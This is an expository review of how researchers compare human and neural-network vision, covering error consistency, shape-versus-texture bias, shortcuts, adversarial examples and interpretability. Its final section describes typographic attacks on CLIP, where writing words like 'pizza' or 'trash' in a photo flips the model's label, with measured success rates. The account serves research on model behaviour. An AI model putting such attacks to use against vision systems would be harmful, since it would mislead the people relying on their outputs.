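$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 images and get 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, we should expect both to be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so they match on 68 per cent of images by chance. The table shows how $\kappa$ changes with the number of errors they share.

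| Shared errors | Both right | Observed match | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the proportion of answers that one system would have to copy from the other, while answering independently the rest of the time. A $\kappa$ of 0.5 corresponds to copying half of the answers.

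Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to use the same strategy. They are clearly not sufficient, since two sorting programs can produce the same list every time by different steps. $\kappa$ also doesn't depend on which wrong answer each system gave, so if a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a kettle, this counts as a match.

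"Necessary" seems too strong when systems are noisy. If all the images are equally hard and random noise causes every error, two copies of the same recogniser will have a $\kappa$ of about zero. A low $\kappa$ between a person and a network is therefore informative only when compared with the $\kappa$ between two people, whose answers are also noisy.

The networks tested in 2020 did badly by that standard. On cue-conflict images, the average $\kappa$ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system and then a leader on Brain-Score, did no better, at 0.066. The two networks had a $\kappa$ of 0.711 with each other, so CORnet-S made much the same errors as ResNet-50 despite its different design.

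A low $\kappa$ can be partly due to a difference in accuracy between the person and the network. Suppose a person gets 95 of 100 images right and a network gets 60. Even if the network fails on all five images that the person got wrong, $\kappa$ is only 0.15. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such differences explain at least part of the low consistency that Geirhos and colleagues reported.

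Klein and colleagues also calculated how uncertain these values are by repeatedly resampling the results for 52 networks on distorted images. People were still more consistent with each other than with the networks, but the uncertainty was too large to separate any network from its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each person or network, on images hard enough that accuracy is around 75 per cent.

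### Where current models stand

Newer models share more errors with people. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unfamiliar images for networks trained on data from the web, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on silhouettes of objects that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also had errors as consistent with people's as people's were with each other's, while the other 30 had a median of 78 per cent of that level.

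This is a big improvement on the near-zero values of 2020, though silhouettes were already the images on which better networks made more human-like errors. The test used only 80 images, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so it is weak evidence about which models are closest to people. Being more accurate than people also limits how high a model's $\kappa$ can be. The title overstates the results, because more accurate models tended to be somewhat more consistent with people (rank correlation 0.38).

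*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 20 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and people answered 960 questions about images. Models that process the question and image together tended to fail on the same questions as people who viewed the images at their own pace, more often than accuracy alone would predict. Kang and colleagues don't conclude that the mechanisms are the same, which seems right, since some questions may be hard for almost any method.

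### Performance and competence

Firestone distinguishes what a system does on a particular test (its performance) from what it is able to do (its competence), and this distinction matters for all these comparisons. As Lonnqvist and colleagues summarise Firestone's proposal, a fair comparison should give machines the limits people have, give people the limits machines have, and adapt the task to each.

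In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, whether seven of the 20 models beat people depended on how the researchers tested the people. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they were right 66.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0 per cent of the time, and only six of the same models beat them.

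The second condition is closer to how models normally work, since they have the question when they answer and the image doesn't disappear. But the comparison still wasn't quite equal, because people saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. On a benchmark called V\*, which often asks about small details in large images, participants scored 60.6 per cent, compared with a published human score of 98.95 per cent on the full benchmark in its original format. Many of the participants' errors there may have happened because they couldn't see the details.

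### Faces chosen to make models disagree

Even a fair test can't separate two models that make the same predictions. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, dealt with this by creating controversial stimuli, images optimised so that competing models make different predictions about them. They compared six networks with the same convolutional design, VGG-16, but different training:

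- One learned to identify people in photographs, and another to identify computer-generated people.
- Two autoencoders learned to compress pictures of faces and rebuild them, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces.
- An inverse-rendering network learned to recover the shape, colouring, expression, pose and lighting behind each computer-generated face.
- The last learned to categorise objects in photographs.

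The researchers then collected judgements from 864 people. In each trial, a participant saw six pairs of faces and arranged them on a vertical scale, from "same person" at the bottom to the most dissimilar pair at the top. The researchers also ranked the pairs for each network, by the distance between its representations of the two faces. They measured how well the two rankings correlated, using the layer of each network that best predicted the other participants' answers.

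Some of the pairs were random. To make the controversial ones, the researchers trained several copies of each network from different random starting weights. They then checked how well one copy's distances predicted another's, a correlation we can call $r_{\text{self}}$, and how well the best rival network predicted them, $r_{\text{rival}}$. In simplified form, the score for each network was

$$u = -e^{-10\,(r_{\text{self}} - r_{\text{rival}})}$$

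If $r_{\text{self}}$ is 0.9 and $r_{\text{rival}}$ is 0.8, the score is −0.37. If the rival's correlation falls to 0.4, the score rises to −0.007, close to its maximum of zero. If the rival's correlation is 0.1 higher than that of the network's own copy, the score is −2.7. A program gradually changed the faces to raise the average score, while keeping them face-like. The formula makes the program concentrate on pairs of networks that are still easy to confuse, because separating a clearly distinct pair further barely raises the score.

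The table shows which networks best predicted people's judgements for each kind of face.

| Faces | Random pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, seen from the front | No significant differences | Four networks beat the identification network and autoencoder trained on generated faces |
| Computer-generated, in varied poses | Inverse rendering, identification (generated faces), autoencoder (photographs) | Inverse rendering, autoencoder (photographs) |
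| Photorealistic | Identification (photographs) | Identification (photographs), object categories |

An experimenter using random frontal faces could have tested any one of these networks, found that it predicted people's responses fairly well, and concluded that its training explained human face perception. The controversial faces showed that two of the six networks predicted responses less well than the other four. Changing the pose or using realistic faces also revealed differences between some networks, even without optimising the faces.

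Across all conditions, the networks for inverse rendering, identification from photographs, and object categorisation did best, with no significant differences among them. People disagree with each other, so no model can predict everyone perfectly, but all six networks fell well short of the best score this disagreement allows.

Guo and colleagues suggest that human face perception may be optimised both to infer the causes of an image and to ignore irrelevant variation. The results are consistent with this, but which network did best depended heavily on the kind of face. The inverse-rendering network did best on faces from the same graphics model used to make its training pictures, and the network trained to identify people in photographs did best on realistic faces. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity with the type of image may explain some of these differences.

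This also affects how much weight to give the hollow-face experiment by Yildirim and colleagues, in which a network that recovered the causes of an image matched people better than one trained to recognise identity. Their test pictures also came from a graphics program, so the comparison is worth repeating with photographs of real masks.

### Do the networks use the same facial features?

Controversial faces show which network predicts people better, but not which features of a face it uses. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied these features directly, using a graphics model that varies a face's three-dimensional shape separately from its surface colouring. Fourteen people saw sets of six random faces, chose the face in each set most like a particular colleague, and rated the similarity. The researchers then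 predicted these ratings from the activations of five networks, and separately from the shapes of the faces.

The better a network predicted people's ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those based on face shape, while surface colouring could not predict the ratings. The best network had learned to redraw faces from the front, whatever their original pose. This is some evidence that the network represents the shape features people rely on, and it is stronger than a correlation across uncontrolled photographs because the experimenters varied shape themselves.

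Surprisingly, a simple statistical summary of the pixels did almost as well as the best network and seemed to use very similar features. When the researchers turned the faces 30 degrees to either side, the best network still identified the colleagues much as people did, but the pixel model generalised poorly. In one other test, with faces made to look 80 years old, the pixel model was slightly closer to people. Someone who had tested only the original faces could easily have concluded that people compare faces by something like their pixels.

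However, Daube and colleagues fitted their predictions to each person's ratings. The result therefore shows that the network's activations contain the shape information people use, but not that the network relies on that information in its own task. The team's attempts to predict the ratings without fitting failed. Guo and colleagues did no fitting, which makes their test harder to pass but makes it less clear which features matter.

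In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for image differences that a network ignores. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in some layer of the network as a natural image does. To make one, the researchers start with noise and adjust it until the activations match.

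Two very different images can end up with the same representation in a network because its layers discard information. For example, a unit that adds the brightness of two pixels gives 4 for the values 3 and 1, and also for 2 and 2. Turning every negative sum into zero loses information too. These losses build up over many layers.

Feather and colleagues generated images, called metamers, that matched an ordinary photograph in a network's late layers. The network treated the metamers as equivalent to the photograph, but people often could not recognise them at all. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network seems to ignore some differences that other networks do not. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

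Metamers are good evidence that a network and a person differ in which images they treat as the same, but they don't show that the two have no features in common. A network could use the same outlines as a person and also respond to patterns that look like noise to people. The search for metamers would tend to find those patterns because it isn't limited to natural-looking images. The test also runs in only one direction, because researchers can't search in the same way for images that produce matching responses deep inside a human brain and then show them to a network.

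## How do failures show which cues an image classifier uses?

Error consistency and model metamers can show that a network differs from people without showing which cues the network uses. For everyday objects, most research on these cues has focused on whether networks rely on shape or texture.

### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used cue-conflict images to test whether convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as many researchers once thought. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

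The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three from each category, such as a close-up of elephant skin or rows of bottles. A style-transfer program then combined one object photograph with one texture picture at a time to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. The program adjusts an image until a network's filters respond to its contours as they do to the object's, while the overall statistics of the responses match those of the texture. These statistics don't record where in the picture each response occurs.

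People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks' answers were sorted into the same 16 categories. The shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture. If a network answers by shape on 200 images, by texture on 600 and in some other way on 400, its shape bias is 25 per cent.

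People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The four networks' scores ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1 per cent. All four had correctly classified every source picture, so they could recognise both cues before the program combined them.

Simpler tests supported the same conclusion but were harder to interpret. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on pictures that showed only edges, but this might just be because such pictures were too unlike the training photographs.

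Geirhos and colleagues then redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent after ordinary training. The low score therefore came largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

### Do newer models still prefer texture?

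Newer models generally rely more on shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed the same images to vision-language models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent, well above the old ResNet-50's but well below people's. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not apply to the best current ones.

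Much of this bias seems to come from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. Gavrikov and colleagues compared the bias of 11 models with that of their encoders, and in nine the difference was less than five percentage points. The researchers also moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent by changing only the prompt, so the measured bias depends on both the model and the wording of the question.

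Training can also make models rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that models guided by language during training shifted markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that models recognised objects by shape after training modelled on how human vision develops. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models, which learn what images look like and not just how to label them, rely much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do. It also finds large differences between kinds of object, which are not visible in an average.

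### What does the shape bias leave out?

The shape bias doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model recognising 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one recognising 80 and 20 per cent. A training method can therefore raise the shape bias just by making a model worse at recognising textures.

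Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the possible answers. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they gave the shape's label for 4 per cent of the cue-conflict images and the texture's for 21 per cent. With the restricted choice, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. These averages would give a shape bias of 16 per cent with all the labels and 40 per cent with the restricted set. So the restriction distorts the score, but it made these networks look less biased towards texture.

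The human score is also hard to interpret, because some of the 96 per cent shape bias may reflect textures that people couldn't make out. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their answers agreed at 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

To avoid these problems, Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, and scored each model by how high it ranked the correct label among all possible labels. ResNet-50's texture bias fell from 0.77 on the cue-conflict images to 0.49, or almost no bias. All six versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision models, were biased towards shape.

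However, the shapes and textures came from different categories, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture. The researchers chose each category because people can recognise it well by that cue, so other choices could have raised or lowered the 0.49. The test also measures how well a model can use each cue alone, which may not predict which cue it follows when the two conflict.

### Removing one cue at a time

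Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The "texture" in the images also includes colour and pieces of outline. It fills the background as well as the object, so there is more of it than in an ordinary photograph. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

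Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

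| Viewer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth, while the 6-by-6 shuffle reduced it by almost three-quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. Modern training greatly reduced this reliance, and the results of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, were closest to people's.

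The conflict and removal tests can disagree and both be correct, because the first measures which cue wins when the two conflict and the second measures whether the classifier needs each cue. The cat-and-dog classifier adds up outline $s$ and texture $t$ as $as + bt$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. On a cat's outline with a dog's texture, the score is $1 - 2 = -1$, so texture wins every conflict and the shape bias is zero. But if an experimenter removes the texture from an ordinary cat, the score is 1 and the answer is still "cat". Removing the outline instead leaves a score of 2, which also gives "cat", so the classifier can do without either cue as long as it has the other.

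The amount of each cue in an image also affects the result. Suppose an outline adds 2 to the score, while a texture adds 1 when it covers only the object, as in ordinary photographs, and 3 when it also fills the background, as in the cue-conflict images. Shape then contributes more than texture in ordinary photographs but less in the cue-conflict images. Burgert and colleagues suspect this happened in the original test.

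Their own design has a similar problem, because it didn't remove equal amounts of each cue. By their measurements, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape could therefore still lose much more accuracy from the shuffle than from the smoothing.

Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 6-by-6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide, so only about 3 per cent of 33-pixel patches fit inside a single tile. Shuffling would therefore disturb even a classifier that looked only at patches that size and ignored their arrangement.

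Comparing viewers within one column of the table is safer, because they all faced the same change. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by 2 per cent and the basic ResNet-50's by 20 per cent. So the old networks depended on fine texture much more than people do, even if it wasn't their most important cue, and that seems a better summary than either paper's title.

### How far can a classifier get with small patches?

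Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took a more constructive approach and built a classifier that cannot use overall shape. Their BagNets look at small square patches of an image one at a time. For each patch, the network calculates how strongly it supports each label, and the final score for a label is the average over all the patches:

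$$S_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} e_{\text{label}}(p)$$

Here $e_{\text{label}}(p)$ is the evidence for the label from patch $p$. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are. A picture of five loose bicycle wheels would give more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a whole bicycle.

A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 per cent of the image, ranked the correct label among its top five out of 1,000 for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 does so for 92.9 per cent. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the BagNet still reached 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet. A high score on ImageNet therefore can't show that a network uses overall shape.

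BagNets ignore overall shape, but ordinary networks may not, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that ordinary networks also just add up local evidence. If they do, covering several well-separated patches together should lower a network's score by the sum of the drops from covering each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks.

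VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent when a program scrambled the parts of the pictures, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program was designed to preserve the statistics of features in VGG-type networks.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found a way to test models' use of overall shape without damaging the picture. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Since the patches are identical, only their arrangement can distinguish the two animals. A model gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right in about one of every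 81 pairs.

Scores varied widely across the 86 models. A transformer trained on labelled pictures got 24 per cent of the pairs right, while SigLIP, a vision-language model of similar size, got 78 per cent, although their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same. BagNets scored near chance. The anagrams look like black paintings on grey, and the two transformers were trained on different collections of pictures, so part of the gap between them may come from how many similar pictures each collection contained.

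Training on stylised pictures had raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81 per cent, but it had little or no effect on this score. So a network can classify images more by shape than by texture without using the overall arrangement of an object's parts, perhaps by relying on local contours. Across all the models, the two scores correlated at 0.64.

### Shortcuts

BagNets also make it easy to see which patches led to an answer. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. They mistook a miniskirt with lettering on it for a book jacket.

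Relying on the fingers is a shortcut, a heuristic that works on the training data and fails when conditions change. Researchers often compare shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a computer equivalent in a classifier that recognised horses well. It was not a neural network but an older type, called a Fisher vector classifier. The researchers made attribution maps for its answers with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the final score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Unit $i$ receives

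$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the share already given to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $z_{ij}$ is how much unit $i$ contributed to it. If a unit has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The process ends at the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score.

For some horse pictures, the map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The researchers edited pictures to check whether the tag affected the answer. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the answer "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task hardly changed its answer when the tag was removed.

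Ordinary testing had missed the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection, so the shortcut worked on them too.

### Grouping maps and errors automatically

Nobody can inspect thousands of attribution maps by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them automatically. Their program makes a map for every picture of a given category, shrinks the maps to the same size, and clusters similar ones. It then calculates how clearly the clusters separate, and a person looks at the clearest ones. For horses it found four:

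- maps that highlighted the horse and rider;
- maps that highlighted a tag in upright pictures;
- maps that highlighted a tag in wide pictures;
- maps that highlighted hurdles and other signs of horse riding.

Clustering the maps instead of the photographs matters because two similar photographs of horses can get the same answer for different reasons.

The method also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips added at the edges to make each picture square, which were usually plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes. Changing how the program filled in the strips strongly affected the network's answers.

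A cluster is easiest to find when the shortcut tends to appear in the same place, as the tags and strips did. A shortcut that depends on the overall colour of a picture, or on an object that can appear anywhere in it, might not form a cluster. A person also has to work out what the maps in a cluster have in common.

Other methods group the errors and suggest a name for each group. A typical program uses a vision-language model to represent both test pictures and phrases as points. It looks for clusters of pictures with a high error rate, then finds a phrase, such as "boats on land", whose point lies close to each cluster.

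A program that examines hundreds of groups will find some with high error rates by chance, so researchers need to check each group on new pictures.

A group of errors can be real even if its name misidentifies the cause. Boats on land might also tend to be close to the camera or have their hulls fully visible, and either could be causing the errors. Researchers could test whether the land is the cause by editing a picture to move the same boat from water to land, much as the tag was pasted onto the Ferrari.

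### At what point does face recognition fail?

Another approach is to damage a picture gradually and record when recognition fails. Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) did this for five face-recognition programs in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*. They first removed any faces that a program already confused, so that later errors would come from the damage. They then applied one change at a time, such as blur, noise or lower contrast, in 200 steps of increasing strength. Plotting the percentage of faces still matched at each step shows where a program starts to fail.

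FaceNet and OpenFace are two programs based on the same published design from Google. On a standard set of photographs, FaceNet was right 99.2 per cent of the time and OpenFace 92.9 per cent. But the curves showed that FaceNet failed at lower levels of almost every kind of damage than OpenFace did.

The researchers therefore compared the two programs' code and training data. FaceNet's developers had excluded difficult pictures, such as partly hidden faces, from its training set, and the researchers think this is the most likely cause. That is plausible, but the programs also differed in their network design and in how they located the face. Retraining FaceNet with the difficult pictures included would test the explanation.

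Comparing how different kinds of change affect a program gives better evidence of which cues it uses than a failure point alone, which shows only how much damage the program can tolerate. For computer-generated faces, a blink severely reduced matching in three of the five programs but hardly affected the other two. This suggests that the three rely more on the appearance of open eyes.

Strict matching thresholds could also explain the failures. A match counted only if its score exceeded a threshold, and the procedure for choosing each program's threshold favoured high ones. A program might therefore reject a blinking face even if it still gave the right person the highest score. The researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the right person still ranked first.

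They also tested 14 people, who did better than the programs on some kinds of picture and worse on others. But the people chose the most similar of three faces and had no threshold to meet, so their failure points aren't directly comparable with the programs'.

### Do adversarial examples reveal cues?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of these changes alter cues that predict the right answer but that people can't see. If they are right, many of the errors reflect how the network normally works and aren't just quirks of that network.

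They call a cue useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after the worst possible small change to the image. For example, the strength of a faint pattern might average +0.2 in pictures of cats and −0.2 in pictures of dogs. If an unnoticeable change to each picture can shift that strength by 0.5, it can lower the average for cats to −0.3. The pattern is useful because it helps to classify ordinary pictures, but it isn't robust.

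To test whether networks use such cues, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.
2. They took each training photograph and chose a different category as its target, such as "horse" for a dog.
3. They changed the photograph slightly until the trained network classified it as the target.
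4. They labelled the changed photograph with the target, so a picture that still looked like a dog now had the label "horse".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures only, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, each category had its own fixed target, so all the dogs might become "horses". They repeated the experiment with a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of ordinary photographs that the new network classified correctly.

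| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The version with fixed targets works like a cue-conflict test during training. A network that learned only from what people can see would call ordinary dogs "horses" and get almost everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 per cent, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint changes, and the patterns it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs.

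### Objections to the experiment

Three responses to the paper questioned this interpretation. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that when the targets are random, the small changes can also introduce weak traces of robust cues, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. This is much less of a problem with fixed targets, because the robust cues then point towards the wrong answer.

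Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without changing any pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training photographs it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on correctly labelled photographs. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the adversarial changes aren't needed for this result.

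In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the useful cues are what pass from one network to the other. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background, the second learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. This explains Wallace's result well, but it also shows that a network can learn from wrong labels through cues that people can see. The evidence for invisible cues therefore has to come from the fixed-target version, where relying on the visible content would lead to wrong answers.

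The most informative response, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), describes adversarial examples that fool only one network. Nakkiran changed each picture to mislead that network while ten others still recognised it. The changed pictures fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Pictures changed by the standard method fooled a new network 52.1 per cent of the time.

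Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of picture. The table shows how often the new network gave the correct answer, which it could learn only from the faint changes, and how often it gave the answer it had learned from the visible content.

| How Nakkiran changed the pictures | Correct answer | Answer taught by visible content |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.7% | 40.4% |
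| Method that fools one network | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The changes that fool only one network taught the new network almost nothing useful, so some adversarial errors are quirks. Even with the standard method, the new network here relied more on visible content than on the faint cues. The balance reversed, to 33.2 and 27.3 per cent, when Nakkiran limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel. How much networks seem to rely on faint cues therefore depends on how the experimenter changes the pictures.

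Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes examples that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Researchers can tell them apart by checking whether an example also fools separately trained networks and whether a new network can learn anything from it.

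Even the useful invisible cues may be less general than they first appeared. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these cues were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They describe the cues as shortcuts specific to one way of training. A network trained with labels may therefore depend on these cues even if another network can recognise the same objects without them.

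## How is an inferred heuristic traced to parts inside a network?

Cutting the source tag out of horse photographs showed that a classifier relied on the tag, but not which of its parts responded to the tag. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the network and change it. The full cycle has five steps:

1. Observe a systematic failure. For example, a photograph of a dog gets the label "pizza" when somebody writes "pizza" on it.
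2. State a heuristic that would produce the failure, such as treating written words as evidence of what a picture shows.
3. Find the units whose activity follows the cue, or a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many units' activations.
4. Change that activity without changing the image, and check whether the answer changes as the heuristic predicts. This is a causal intervention.
5. Work out from those parts a failure that nobody has seen yet, and test whether it occurs.

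Behaviour alone gives a list of heuristics that fit the errors. Finding units that respond to the cue in one of these heuristics shows that the network detects the cue, but not that it uses it. Intervening on those units tests whether the network uses the cue, and checking a new prediction tests whether the explanation holds beyond the images it was based on.

The simplest intervention switches off unit $i$ by setting its activation $a_i$ to zero. Its effect on the score $S$ for a label, given an image $x$, is

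$$\Delta_i(x) = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } a_i = 0)$$

Suppose switching off a unit lowers the network's score for "pizza" from 6 to 1 when the picture shows a dog with "pizza" written on it. If the unit passes on information about written words, switching it off should barely affect the score for a real pizza without any writing. If that score also drops from 6 to 1, the unit responds to pizza in general.

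These checks are far harder in a brain. In 2005 researchers reported a human brain cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* notes that comparable recordings came from people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in the brain. Electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of cells, and researchers can't switch off one chosen cell, show the same picture again and then restore the cell. People also remember having seen the picture before. A network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so any change in its answer must come from the intervention. Researchers can also switch off thousands of other units, one after another, as controls.

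### Written words that change CLIP's answer

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on pictures and captions from the internet to give each picture and its caption similar representations. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a chihuahua" and choosing the closest phrase. Writing in a picture is often related to what the picture shows, so using that writing is a sensible heuristic for matching pictures to captions.

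*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports a severe failure of this heuristic. The model's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. With the word "pizza" written across the picture eight times, it gave "pizza" 83.7 per cent and "Chihuahua" 1.5 per cent. The table shows how often adding other words to 1,000 photographs made a simple classifier, trained on CLIP's activations, give a chosen label.

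| Writing added | Label it produced | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues found "shark" by trying short category names, and the other three by looking for units that seemed sensitive to particular writing. One unit responds to pictures of piggy banks and to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Another responds to waste containers and to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces.

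These examples make more sense if the writing and the object activate some of the same units in CLIP than if CLIP merely matches the spelling of a word to the spelling of a label, since dollar signs don't spell "piggy bank". But the table lists attacks that worked, so it doesn't show how well an arbitrary word would work.

The research didn't follow the order of the cycle. According to the contributor notes, CLIP's developer Alec Radford first noticed that the model was learning to read, and proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The errors were therefore partly predicted, which makes them better evidence for the heuristic.

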